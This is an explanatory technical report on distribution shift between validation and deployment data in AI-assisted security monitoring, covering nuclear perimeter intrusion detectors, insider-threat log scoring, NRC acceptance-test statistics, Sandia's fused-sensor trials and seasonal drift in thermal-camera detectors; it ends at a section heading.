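# Distribution shift between validation and deployment data in AI security monitoring

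## What is being monitored, and what does distribution shift mean here?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train and validate a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. In security monitoring, these systems raise or filter alarms. Some guard a physical boundary using cameras, radars and fence sensors. Others use computer and badge logs to look for insider threat, meaning harm by people who already have legitimate access. In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) collected the views of 15 specialists from US national laboratories on where AI could help protect nuclear sites. A majority picked physical security monitoring as a top priority, and many picked insider-threat detection.

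Developers validate a system by running it on data with known answers and counting the errors. The result holds for those data but may not hold next winter, at another site or after a change of office software. Following a single alarm from start to finish makes the weak points easier to see.

### An alarm at the fence

Suppose a camera overlooks the cleared strip between two fences at a nuclear plant, and someone climbs the outer fence at night. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how video motion detection works in such a place. The simplest software stores one frame, compares the next with it, and uses a third to confirm any change in brightness. More elaborate products group the changed pixels into a blob and measure its size, speed and direction, which are the features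 the classifier uses. The classifier combines them into a score, a single number for how closely the movement resembles an intrusion. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends an alarm to the alarm station.

The choice of threshold is a compromise. A person in a grey suit against a grey background changes the brightness very little, and a distant person who fills a tenth of the screen's height may cover only 0.25 percent of its area. A setting sensitive enough to detect both people also produces alarms from much smaller things that stand out against the background.

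A human operator then looks at frames from the moment of the alarm, since the intruder may already have left the picture, and decides whether to send guards. Bowen and colleagues do not count an alarm as detection until someone has assessed it.

Machine learning can also be used after a sensor alarms. *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper from Sandia National Laboratories by Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues, proposes placing a classifier between the sensor and the operator. When a microwave or infrared sensor alarms, the classifier receives the accompanying video. If it attributes the alarm to a harmless cause with high confidence, the system logs the alarm but does not display it. If it is less confident, the operator gets a warning and the classifier's best guess. If it confidently identifies an intrusion, the alarm goes straight to the operator. This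 spares operators much tedious viewing, but if the classifier confidently mistakes an intruder for a harmless cause, nobody in the alarm station learns of the intruder, even though the sensor worked. The classifiers were about 93 percent accurate at separating people from background in one library of fence-line video. Galiardi and colleagues left tests on other sites, with other camera views, to future work.

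### An alert from the logs

Insider-threat monitoring starts with routine events such as logins, file copies, e-mails and badge swipes. Software combines these into daily features for each employee, such as the number of files copied to removable drives or the number of logins outside working hours. The usual unit of analysis is the user-day, which is one employee's activity on one day.

The software then scores each user-day by comparing it with a baseline, a stored description of normal behaviour. The baseline may come from the employee's own past weeks, from colleagues in the same role, or from both. If someone who normally copies five files a day copies 400 one evening, that user-day gets a high score. Analysts receive the user-days ranked by score and investigate from the top of the list until they run out of time. They may need to talk to a manager or read personnel records, and the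 answer can still be unclear.

The two chains differ most at this last step. An operator can often settle a fence alarm by looking at the picture, because a person in the cleared strip is out of place. An insider has permission to be there, so the evidence is mostly a departure from habit, and habits often change for innocent reasons. The specialists Baweja and colleagues consulted saw significant limits in current methods, which rely mainly on badge records and camera footage. They pointed to the 2014 sabotage at Doel-4, a Belgian reactor.

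### Counting the errors

*Probability of detection* is the share of real intrusions or malicious acts of a stated kind, under stated conditions, that raise an alarm. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of US training slides, instead multiplies the probability that the sensor alarms by the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly. If a sensor catches 95 percent of intrusions and operators judge 90 percent of the alarms correctly, the result is about 86 percent. In this report, the term covers only whether an alarm is raised, and human assessment is counted separately. Where a classifier filters the alarms, only those it passes to the operator count.

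A *nuisance alarm* is an alarm from a physical sensor with an identifiable harmless cause, such as rain, an animal or moving foliage. Official texts also define this term differently. Bowen and colleagues use it for every alarm without an intruder and reserve "false alarm" for those that the equipment itself generates. The NRC's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) defines a false alarm as one without an apparent cause, and sets a design goal of at most one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. A site with 40 zones could meet both goals and still have 80 alarms a day without an intruder. The draft is not in force. The NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, updated in September 2026, still gives the 1997 revision as the latest issued version.

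Too many such alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. In July 2012 three protesters broke into Y-12, a US Department of Energy (DOE) nuclear-weapons plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the advocacy group POGO, the alarms sounded, but staff ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras in that area did not work. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) also found an inept response to alarms and a failure to maintain critical equipment. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) still expected prolonged high rates of nuisance alarms at Y-12 while the site waited for repairs to its alarm system.

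For logs, a share is more convenient than a count per day. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events or user-days that the system flags. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real threats, which is what an analyst with a full inbox cares about. The two can differ enormously, and the reason is the *base rate*: how common real threats are among all the events examined. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the probability of detection and *f* the false-positive rate, then

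precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one user-day in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor detects 99 percent of malicious user-days and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign ones. Suppose also that a later change in working habits triples the false-positive rate without changing the detection rate.

| Per million user-days | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
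| Malicious user-days | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious user-days flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless user-days flagged | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Precision | about 1% | about 0.3% |

A detector that sounds nearly perfect therefore produces about one real alert in a hundred, and about one in three hundred after the change. In an organisation with 5,000 monitored employees, daily alerts rise from roughly 50 to 150. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent. The assumed base rate is probably too high, since it implies a malicious act every two days in an organisation of that size. At one malicious user-day in a million, the original detector would produce about one real alert in ten thousand.

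### Three ways for the data to change

Let *x* stand for the input, which is the features of a video clip or a user-day, and *y* for the correct answer, threat or harmless. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*).

P(*x*) describes which inputs occur and how often. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each answer once the input is known.

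Under **covariate shift**, P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, snow on the strip between the fences brightens the whole picture, but a person climbing the fence is still an intruder. In the logs, large downloads become more common if a firm hires 200 engineers who download a lot of code for work, but a large download by an engineer is as likely to be innocent as before. Covariate shift can still cause errors, because a classifier learns the relation between input and answer only where it had examples. A classifier trained on summer video has to extrapolate when it snows.

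A **change in base rate** is easier to express with the factors the other way round, as P(*y*) P(*x*|*y*). P(*y*) changes, while threats and harmless events each look the same as before. A protest campaign might raise the number of attempts on a fence from one a year to one a month, with the same ladders and the same routes. Or a company might announce redundancies, and more departing employees take files with them by the usual methods. At a fixed threshold, the probability of detection and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision changes. If malicious user-days in the example became ten times as common, precision would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. P(*y*|*x*) also rises, by Bayes' rule, but the odds of a threat grow by the same factor for every input, so ranking inputs by those odds gives the same order as before.

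**Concept shift** is more serious. The relation between input and answer changes in a way that the base rate cannot account for, so the same input now means something else. If the site opens part of the strip as a walking route for contractors, an image of a person walking there, which used to show an intruder, now shows someone on the way to work. If an employer moves its files to cloud storage, 400 uploads in an evening change from a good sign of theft to an ordinary backup. Moving the threshold does not fix this, because the detector now ranks the wrong events highest.

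In practice, these changes seldom occur separately. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022), a survey of methods for detecting them, points out that when any one of these distributions changes, at least one other must change too, and that the inputs and their relation to the answer often change together.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what the system measures. According to Bowen and colleagues, dry leaves blowing through a microwave beam usually cause no alarm, but wet or icy leaves probably will. If the inputs include a rain gauge, a wet autumn is covariate shift, and more training data from wet days should help. If signal strength is the only input, a strong signal that indicated a person in dry weather may now indicate a leaf. This is concept shift, and a second sensor would help more than any amount of extra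 data from the first. Bayram and colleagues call such unrecorded influences "hidden context".

### Names and causes

Researchers use the terms for these changes inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues define "concept drift" as any change in the joint distribution, which includes a snowfall. They also found that some authors use "concept shift" for a change in P(*y*|*x*), while others use it for any abrupt change. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a study of attacks in network traffic, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" only for changes that redefine the behaviours themselves. They use "data drift" when only the frequencies of those behaviours change, so a snowfall is data drift by their definition.

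The rest of this report uses distribution shift as the general term, and uses covariate shift, change in base rate and concept shift as defined above. *Drift* means distribution shift that develops over time in one installation, so a move from one site to another is a shift but not drift.

Most causes are natural, meaning that nobody intends to weaken the detector. They act over different timescales. Seasons return, so last winter's data may be useful again. Ageing is slow and one-way, as when a camera gradually loses focus. A software update or a reorganisation can change every user's logs overnight. Some sensors partly compensate for such changes. Microwave units adjust their gain to follow very slow changes in the signal, and they usually adapt to rain as well, though the first few seconds of a downpour may still set them off.

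Other shifts are deliberate. An intruder can wait for fog, and an employee who plans a theft can copy a few more files each week until the baseline has risen. The resulting data may look just like natural drift, but an opponent looks for conditions in which the detector is weak.

### Why labels are scarce

In many uses of machine learning, the routine remedy would be to collect recent examples, find the correct labels and measure the error again. This is rarely possible in security monitoring because real attacks are so uncommon. At the base rate in the example, an analyst would have to examine about 100,000 randomly chosen user-days from the current month to find ten malicious ones. At 15 minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work.

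Investigators look at alerts instead, which is sensible, but they learn a good deal about false positives and almost nothing about the malicious days that received low scores. Similarly, the operator of a perimeter alarm filter corrects the doubtful cases, while an intrusion classified as a rabbit with high confidence stays in a log that perhaps nobody reads. A quiet month may therefore mean that there were no attacks or that the detector has stopped finding them.

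Staff can stage intrusions to obtain more labels, but a staged attack includes only what its planners thought of. Michel and colleagues call attack detection a worst case for methods that wait for a change and then react, because attackers adopt new tools as they appear and alter their tactics because defenders track them, while legitimate behaviour also keeps changing. They write about network traffic, and conditions at a fence probably change more slowly. Even so, any labelled attack from last year records what someone did against the detector in use then.

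## What does a passed acceptance test prove about a perimeter system?

An acceptance test is the set of trials a system must pass at a site before anyone relies on it. For a perimeter system, the main trial is a staged intrusion, in which a tester walks, runs or crawls across the detection zone while a colleague in the alarm station notes whether an alarm arrives. A few dozen of these crossings must then serve as the evidence for a claim about every intrusion over the following months.

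### Thirty crossings without a miss

Suppose a system detects all *n* staged crossings. If its true probability of detection is *p* and the crossings are independent, the chance of such a clean run is *p*ⁿ. The lower 95 percent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

A system with less than about a 0.90 probability of detecting each crossing would miss at least one of 30 crossings in more than 95 percent of such tests. Detecting all 30 is therefore reasonable evidence that the system's detection probability is at least about 0.90.

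| Crossings, all detected | Lower 95% bound on detection |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

The bound rises slowly. For long runs, the miss rate that the test cannot rule out is roughly 3/*n*, so cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent takes ten times as many crossings. A single miss is also expensive. With one miss in 30, the bound has to allow for either no miss or one, and solving

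*p*³⁰ + 30*p*²⁹(1 − *p*) = 0.05

gives about 0.85.

Sandia National Laboratories (2015) is similarly cautious in its training notes for security system designers. It says that 30 detections in 30 tries mainly mean that nobody has tested enough to show a detection probability better than 0.9. The notes also mention salesmen who quote 0.97 for their sensors. Supporting that figure at 95 percent confidence would take 99 crossings without a miss.

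Failing the test, though, does not show that a system is bad. A system with a true detection probability of 0.95 detects all 30 crossings only about 21 percent of the time, and it would need a probability of about 0.98 to pass more often than not. The test is therefore a fairly demanding check of performance under the conditions on the day.

### What the crossings have to represent

The calculation rests on two assumptions, the first being that the trials are independent. Thirty crossings by the same tester, along the same line, on the same dry afternoon share most of the conditions that could make a sensor miss. In the extreme case, one shared condition determines all 30 outcomes, so the crossings count as a single trial, and one success supports a bound of only 0.05.

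The other assumption is that the trials come from the conditions of use, and distribution shift breaks it. Let *w* be the share of future intrusions that happen in conditions like those of the test. Let *p*₁ be the probability of detection in those conditions and *p*₂ the probability in all others. The overall probability is

*wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂.

The test puts a lower bound on *p*₁ but not on *p*₂. If 80 percent of intrusions happen in conditions like the test's (*w* = 0.8), 30 clean crossings guarantee an overall detection probability of only 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.72. Extending the run to 299 crossings on similar days raises the guarantee to 0.79, and more dry-weather crossings cannot raise it above 0.80. If the intruder comes only in conditions that the test didn't include, *w* is zero and the test guarantees no minimum detection probability.

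The NRC's draft guide on perimeter alarms notes, for example, that deep snow and drifts can produce voids in a microwave sensor's detection zone. Detecting every test crossing in September therefore puts no limit on how many people could cross the same zone undetected in January snow. *p*₂ may still be high, since a good sensor often works in untested weather, but that judgment has to rest on knowledge of the sensor, not on the count of test crossings.

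Sandia National Laboratories' notes recommend installing the equipment in a test bed with the same environment as the facility, and testing it with people who have the skills and tools of the expected adversary. They say a detection figure is useless without a good description of the test. This advice covers location and adversary, but even a test bed in the right climate can test the equipment in only one season at a time.

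### Hours without a nuisance alarm

A similar bound applies to nuisance alarms. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20)/*T*, or about 3/*T* per hour.

28 hours without a nuisance alarm therefore cannot exclude a rate of 0.107 per hour, or about 2.6 a day. Showing that a zone meets the NRC's design goal of at most one nuisance alarm a day requires 72 hours without one.

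Even 72 hours may be far too short, because the nuisance alarm rate is not constant, and an operator who tests on three dry days would learn very little about the rate in rain. *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, a set of Sandia slides (Russell, 2023), reports that radar and video analytics at one two-fence perimeter produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms from July to December, or roughly 800 a day. At a traditional perimeter, the same kinds of sensor produced about 5,000 on a single rainy day.

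The NRC's 1997 guide describes nuisance alarm rates as extremely specific to location and detection technique, and recommends collecting data for the first year after installation. Staff then use that data to set rates for the site and adjust the commitments in its security plan. The 2023 draft repeats this advice. A year of data covers each season only once, so it provides little evidence about unusual winters, but it is much better than a few days of data. Evidence about detection has to come entirely from staged crossings, because real ones almost never occur.

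### The NRC's testing rules

The 1997 guide, Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 5.44, is still current. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, completed in June 2020, calls it technically out of date and says that it does not account for newer technologies that need different testing. The February 2023 draft, DG-5065, is the proposed Revision 4. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) also proposes revising the agency's security regulations, a change that the NRC's announcement describes as a move from prescriptive requirements to a performance-based framework. Regulatory guides are not binding. They describe methods that the staff will accept, and a plant may propose others.

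DG-5065 separates two kinds of test. An *operability test* checks that the equipment works at all. Someone walks through the zone, and the alarm station confirms an alarm within a few seconds. Plants have to run this test at the beginning and end of each period of use, and at least every seven days if the system operates continuously. A *performance test* measures how well the system detects a difficult intruder. The design goal is a 90 percent probability of detection with 95 percent confidence, for a person of at least 35 kilograms who runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls through the zone.

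Under the first of two testing options, guards walk-test every segment of the perimeter each week and run a full performance test at least twice a year. They identify the segment's weakest point and the approach most likely to succeed there. Then they make 30 crossings there, using all applicable ways of moving and trying the hardest more often if they cannot try each equally. All 30 should raise an alarm. If one does not, staff look for a fault. If they find none, they make ten more crossings and accept 39 detections out of 40. The draft also allows 48 out of 50.

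These pass marks are slightly more lenient than the goal. The exact bounds for 39 out of 40 and 48 out of 50 are about 0.89 and 0.88. The extra crossings also give a weak system more chances to pass. A system with a true detection probability of exactly 0.90 has a 4 percent chance of passing on the first 30 crossings, but about a 9 percent chance if ten more are allowed and about 14 percent if another ten are allowed after that. The real confidence is therefore closer to 86 percent than to 95.

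Mixing the ways of moving matters more. If 30 crossings are divided equally among the five ways, six are crawls, and detecting all six supports a lower bound of only 0.61 on the probability of detecting a crawl. The 90 percent figure applies to the testers' mixture, but an intruder would probably use only one way of moving. Testing at the weakest point tends to understate the segment's performance, because detection should be better elsewhere. But vulnerability varies with the weather, according to the draft, so the weakest point in summer may not be the weakest after a snowfall.

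Testers also have to test the segments in random order. In the draft's example, a site always tests one segment in the morning and another in the afternoon, and mistakes a daily change in sensor sensitivity for a difference between segments. Randomizing the order within a week solves that problem, but a test in July still includes no winter conditions. The draft suggests bad weather as a good time for a realistic test and requires records of environmental conditions, but the pass mark doesn't depend on either.

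The second option comes closer to covering the year. Each week, a tester makes one difficult crossing of each segment instead of the simple walk. If the sensor detects 50 of the year's 52 crossings, the plant can skip the separate performance test. A third miss resets the count.

Fifty detections in 52 crossings give a bound of about 0.88, much the same as under the first option, but these trials include frost, fog and long grass in roughly the proportions found at the site. Their results are also less likely to share a hidden cause than those of 30 crossings in one session. However, each season contributes only about 13 crossings. If all 13 winter crossings are detected, the bound for winter is 0.79. If both permitted misses occur in winter, the segment still passes for the year, but the winter bound is only about 0.59.

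DG-5065 says that plants relying on low-light cameras instead of ordinary lighting should test both the operator and the equipment four times a year, once in each season. While the operator is not watching, staff place real people, dummies, or objects such as a tumbleweed or a rabbit in the darkest parts of the zone. The operator then has five seconds to say what is there. The target is 90 percent accuracy at 95 percent confidence.

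Otherwise, retesting depends on what happens to the equipment. Federal rules require a test before equipment returns to service after each repair or inoperable state, and the draft calls for this to be a performance test. Its examples of an inoperative state are a power disconnection for maintenance and a failure of both main and backup power. Replacing a major component leads to a separate check against the manufacturer's specifications. A retrained classifier might count as a major component, though the wording seems to refer to hardware. The first snow of the year or a new car park outside the fence doesn't change the equipment, so it triggers none of these tests. Staff must still record initial test results and sensitivity settings so that they can notice deterioration later.

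### Testing on recorded video

The UK Home Office's Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) is a library of recorded CCTV footage for testing video analytics. One of its scenarios is a "sterile zone" beside a fence, much like the cleared strip at a nuclear plant. Developers received part of the footage, and the government kept another part private for evaluation.

A video library makes products easy to compare because each one is tested on the same intruders in the same light. It can also include more kinds of weather than a site will have in a week of testing. But the footage comes from other people's cameras and becomes dated as cameras improve, and it cannot test radar. A good score shows that the software can handle a known range of scenes. The buyer still has to find out whether it can handle the scene at their own fence.

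### Sandia's fused sensors

Deliberate Motion Analytics, which Sandia developed with a small company called Management Sciences, is one of the better-documented attempts to get both good detection and few nuisance alarms. It combines the outputs of commercial sensors such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and video analytics.

*A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) describes Sandia's system, which leaves each sensor's sensitivity high and filters out the resulting nuisance alarms. Each sensor reports raw hits with a position and time. Kalman filters, which estimate position and speed from a series of noisy measurements, join hits into possible tracks. A new hit could belong to any of several tracks or to none, so the software keeps the competing explanations until more hits arrive. It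 then uses probability models to estimate whether a track came from a person or from wind, rain or wildlife.

The system raises an alarm only when a track shows deliberate motion towards the site. Leaves move back and forth and raindrops produce hits all over the picture, but an intruder has to make progress towards the site. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) gives an example of how the sensors complement each other, in which a radar detects an intruder that a camera facing the sun misses. In one 15-hour recording that Russell and colleagues show, the system reduced a dense scatter of radar alarms to two, both caused by people crossing the zone.

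The clearest detection figures come from a test beyond the fence, on ground without the usual levelling and gravel. *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026) reports that the system detected all 35 walkers, all 35 runners, all 35 people on hands and knees, and all 35 belly crawlers. For each group, Russell gives a detection probability of 92 percent at 95 percent confidence, which agrees with the formula. Testing each way of moving in its own 35 trials avoids the mixing problem in the NRC's procedure.

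The same test included a 28-hour collection of nuisance alarms, and none remained after filtering. The 2023 slides place what is evidently the same trial in a desert and put the raw alarms at over 150,000, or about one and a half per second. The slides give the same figure for six months at the two-fence site, so one of the two counts may be a mistake. Whatever the raw count was, seeing no alarms after filtering in 28 hours rules out only rates above about 2.6 a day.

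A larger series simulated the layout of a small modular reactor, a compact type of nuclear plant. Russell reports over 576 trials: 408 crossings at right angles to the boundary, 120 at the corners and 48 on the diagonal. He says that detection and nuisance alarms both comfortably met the US Department of Energy's perimeter requirements. The variety of paths is useful because many sensors have difficulty at corners. However, more crossings of one test field reduce uncertainty only about that field.

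Results for drones were more mixed. In 95 flights, Sandia compared three commercial radars alone with the same radars fused with a passive radio receiver. The receiver alone detected 25 percent of the drones and had no nuisance alarms.

| Radar | Detection alone | Detection after fusion | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | Nuisance alarms a day, after fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
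| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

Russell summarises the improvement in detection as "10% to 83%", a range of relative gains over each radar alone. The best combination still missed about one drone in eight. Fusion removed most nuisance alarms in every case, but the final detection rate depended heavily on which radar the system started with.

### Which weather and which sites

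Russell's slides from 2023 give the conditions for four trials on the ground.

| Trial | Conditions | Detection against DOE requirements | Nuisance alarms after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-fence perimeter, 2015 | July to December | Exceeded | 1 in six months |
| Beyond the fence | Desert | Exceeded | None in 28 hours |
| DC Cook plant, shore of Lake Michigan | February and March 2022, cold | Exceeded, except for runners | In 61 hours, none from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife |
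| Waterford plant, Louisiana | August 2022, rainy season | Exceeded where the radar had a clear view | In 15 days, none from rain and under 1 a day from birds |

The two-fence result is strong evidence on nuisance alarms. One event in about 184 days gives an upper bound on the alarm rate of roughly one every 39 days, for that site in that half of the year. The trials at the two plants are shorter but perhaps more informative, because they show what changed with the location. Beside the lake, the filter handled waves, which look nothing like a person heading for the fence, but not wildlife, at least not well enough. An animal walking steadily towards a plant moves deliberately, as a person would. Runners got past often enough that the system missed the standard, and Russell says it needed a faster sensor.

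Neither problem appeared in the desert. If the desert test had been the only one, 140 detections in 140 crossings and a clean 28 hours would have seemed to justify installing the system anywhere. Together, the trials cover heat, cold, rain and waves. But Russell's summaries don't mention snow or fog, and no site has a reported nuisance record for a full year.

The staged intruders also differ from real ones. The desert runners moved at 10 feet per second or more, while DG-5065 defines running as about 16 feet per second. A tracking system gets fewer hits on a faster runner before the runner reaches the other side. A crawler moving at the draft's speed of about an inch per second takes about 25 minutes to cross a 40-metre zone, and the software has to maintain the same track throughout.

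The testing at Waterford and the plan for later tests both use a 12-inch aluminium ball to represent a person crawling on their belly. Russell estimates that the ball has a radar cross-section of 0.07 square metres and the person 0.1, so the ball should be harder for radar to detect. This reasoning does not apply to a thermal camera, which responds to heat, or to video software that has learned the shape of a person. For those systems, the testers introduced a shift in the test data by using the ball.

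The trials are also hard to combine because the equipment changed between them. The 2015 perimeter used radar and video, a 2018 demonstration used radar and thermal radar, and the test bed that Russell planned for 2026 has radar, lidar and thermal cameras. A result with one set of sensors is only indirect evidence about another. The software will change too. When Russell wrote the plan, the algorithm was development code in Python, and Sandia intended to move it to a more robust language before commercial use.

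The plan does require new baseline tests after any change to the algorithm. These consist of 11 crossings for each of three kinds of movement, at different distances along the zone. Russell describes them as a check that everything works, not a full performance test, for which he would want at least 30 crossings. Detecting all 11 crossings supports a lower bound of only 0.76 on the probability of detection, so the check would catch a broken system but could easily pass one that had become somewhat worse at detecting crawlers.

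After a meeting in July 2024, the NRC requested a vulnerability assessment before it considers the system further. In this assessment, specialists who know how the algorithm works try to cross the zone undetected. Russell's 2026 slides give June 2026 as the completion date, and under the plan, any weaknesses the teams find are expected to be classified. The attempts do not yield a probability of detection, because the testers choose them for being difficult, but they can reveal a condition in which detection is poor that hundreds of ordinary crossings might miss.

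## How much do perimeter detectors lose when the season or the site changes?

Sandia's trials changed the site, the season and the equipment together, so nobody can tell from them how much any one change reduced performance. To measure that, researchers have to train a detector once and test it, without retraining, on labelled recordings from other seasons or sites. For seasons, the most complete record comes from one thermal camera on a Danish harbour front, where a simple detector's score fell by almost three-quarters between January and September. For sites, a small study tested fences and walls fitted with fibre-optic cable. In one part of that study, most of the ordinary classifiers did worse at a new installation than a classifier that always gave the same answer.

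### The same person in February and July

Warm objects emit more infrared radiation than cold ones, and a thermal camera turns the difference into a picture. Some cameras convert the radiation into actual temperatures. Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023), in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*, explain that security monitoring does not need this, and that such cameras cost much more than those that produce a relative image. In a relative image, the coldest point in view is black, the warmest is white, and everything else falls in between. If *C* and *H* are the coldest and hottest temperatures in view, the simplest rule gives a point at temperature *T* the grey level

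*g* = 255 × (*T* − *C*) / (*H* − *C*).

Suppose such a camera films the same person on a February night and on a July afternoon.

| | February night | July afternoon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coldest and hottest points in view | −11 °C and 29 °C | 10 °C and 50 °C |
| Person | 25 °C, grey level 230 | 30 °C, grey level 128 |
| Ground | −1 °C, grey level 64 | 40 °C, grey level 191 |

The person's surface is only five degrees warmer in July than in February, but the person now appears darker than the ground instead of brighter. On some mild morning in between, the ground reaches the same temperature as the person, who almost disappears from the image. This is called thermal crossover. A hotter object can also change how the person appears. If a vehicle with a 90 °C engine drives into the February scene, the person's temperature stays the same but their grey level drops from 230 to 91.

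This is mostly covariate shift for a classifier that uses the whole image, because a dark figure on bright paving is still a person, but it is concept shift for a cruder rule that detects only bright patches.

### A harbour camera through the year

*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) presents thermal recordings made by a fixed camera in Aalborg from January to August. The average temperature ranged from about −0.5 °C in February to 17 °C in August, and the pictures show the inversion of greys described above. Johansen and colleagues later extended the labels and ran a public competition on the data.

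Both groups scored detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP). An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Researchers rank the boxes by confidence and, at each point down the list, calculate precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. A perfect detector scores 1.

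mAP depends on how precisely the detector places its boxes, so an mAP of 0.3 does not mean that it finds 30 percent of intruders. Most people in the harbour pictures are tiny. If a box 8 pixels wide and 16 high is off by two pixels both horizontally and vertically, its overlap with the correct box is only 0.49. That is below even the lenient threshold of 0.5, although a guard would still look in the right place. The competition averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the scores further.

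mAP can also understate the loss because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If every score halved in summer, mAP would stay the same, but a working alarm with a fixed threshold might never sound.

Nikolov and colleagues trained two standard detectors on 100 frames from February and tested them on 100 frames each from January, April and August. YOLOv5 scored 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August, and Faster R-CNN scored 0.64, 0.26 and 0.32. A detection needed an overlap of only 0.5 with the labelled box to count as correct. The samples are small, and the April figures in particular may be partly due to chance, because the drop was as large as August's although April averaged only 4.5 °C.

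The competition, held in 2022, was much larger and used 1,689 two-minute clips with labelled people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Contestants trained models on footage from the coldest day in February, a week that included it, or the whole month, and the organisers tested the models on footage from January and from March to September. They chose the coldest data for training because objects vary least in appearance in the cold. The baseline was YOLOv5 with its default settings.

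| Training data and detector | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day, baseline | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.115 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| One day, second place | 0.306 | 0.295 | 0.291 | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.190 | 0.262 | 0.142 |
| One day, winner | 0.305 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.267 | 0.275 | 0.231 | 0.283 | 0.296 |
| One month, baseline | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.183 |
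| One month, winner | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.478 |

The day-trained baseline lost 72 percent of its January score by September. The day-trained winner lost 24 percent by July but was back within 3 percent of its January score in September, so the loss seems to depend on conditions rather than on elapsed time. Johansen and colleagues found that the scores of all the methods they examined fell as the scene got warmer. Scores rose with humidity, perhaps because humid days are cloudier and the picture is more even.

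Temperature does not fully explain the differences between months. The month-trained winner did better in September than in January, and the day-trained baseline did worst in September, which is seldom the hottest month in Denmark. Each of the four classes has equal weight in the score, and motorcycles are rare, so a few unusually easy or difficult motorcycles could also change a month's score considerably.

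A test in January would have missed the most important difference in the table. The two leading day-trained detectors were nearly tied that month, at 0.306 and 0.305, but by September one scored twice as high as the other. With a week of February training data instead of a single day, the gap disappeared, and the second team scored 0.466 in September against the winner's 0.454.

Going from a week of training data to a month helped much less. The winner's average, weighted towards the months furthest from February, rose from 0.280 with a day to 0.324 with a week and 0.338 with a month. The second team used only the week's data even where the rules allowed the month, because more data had not improved its results. Johansen and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data matters much more than quantity. The earlier study supports this. When Nikolov and colleagues added 100 frames from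 one week in March, YOLOv5's score rose from 0.49 to 0.66 in April and from 0.48 to 0.61 in August, though this also doubled the amount of data.

The contestants had an advantage that security operators lack, because the organisers divided each test month in half and let teams submit trial predictions on one half before the final. Seventeen teams submitted 267 sets of predictions for the one-day track. The winning team had therefore already received feedback from September before its detector's final score for that month, and the detector might well have done worse in a season that nobody had seen.

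*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with more than a million frames from nine months of monitoring, almost seven million labels, and weather data for every clip. The counts match those that Aalborg University gives for the extended harbour recordings, so LTDv2 probably comes from the same camera, not a second site. Its main contribution is a larger common test. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that used LTDv2. Fourteen teams reached the final phase, but some failures still depended on the month, and most errors came from misplaced boxes and wrong classes. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts* (Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund, 2026) claims steadier rankings from month to month for a detector that chooses among several specialised networks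 based on each image's appearance.

### Fibre-optic cable on another fence

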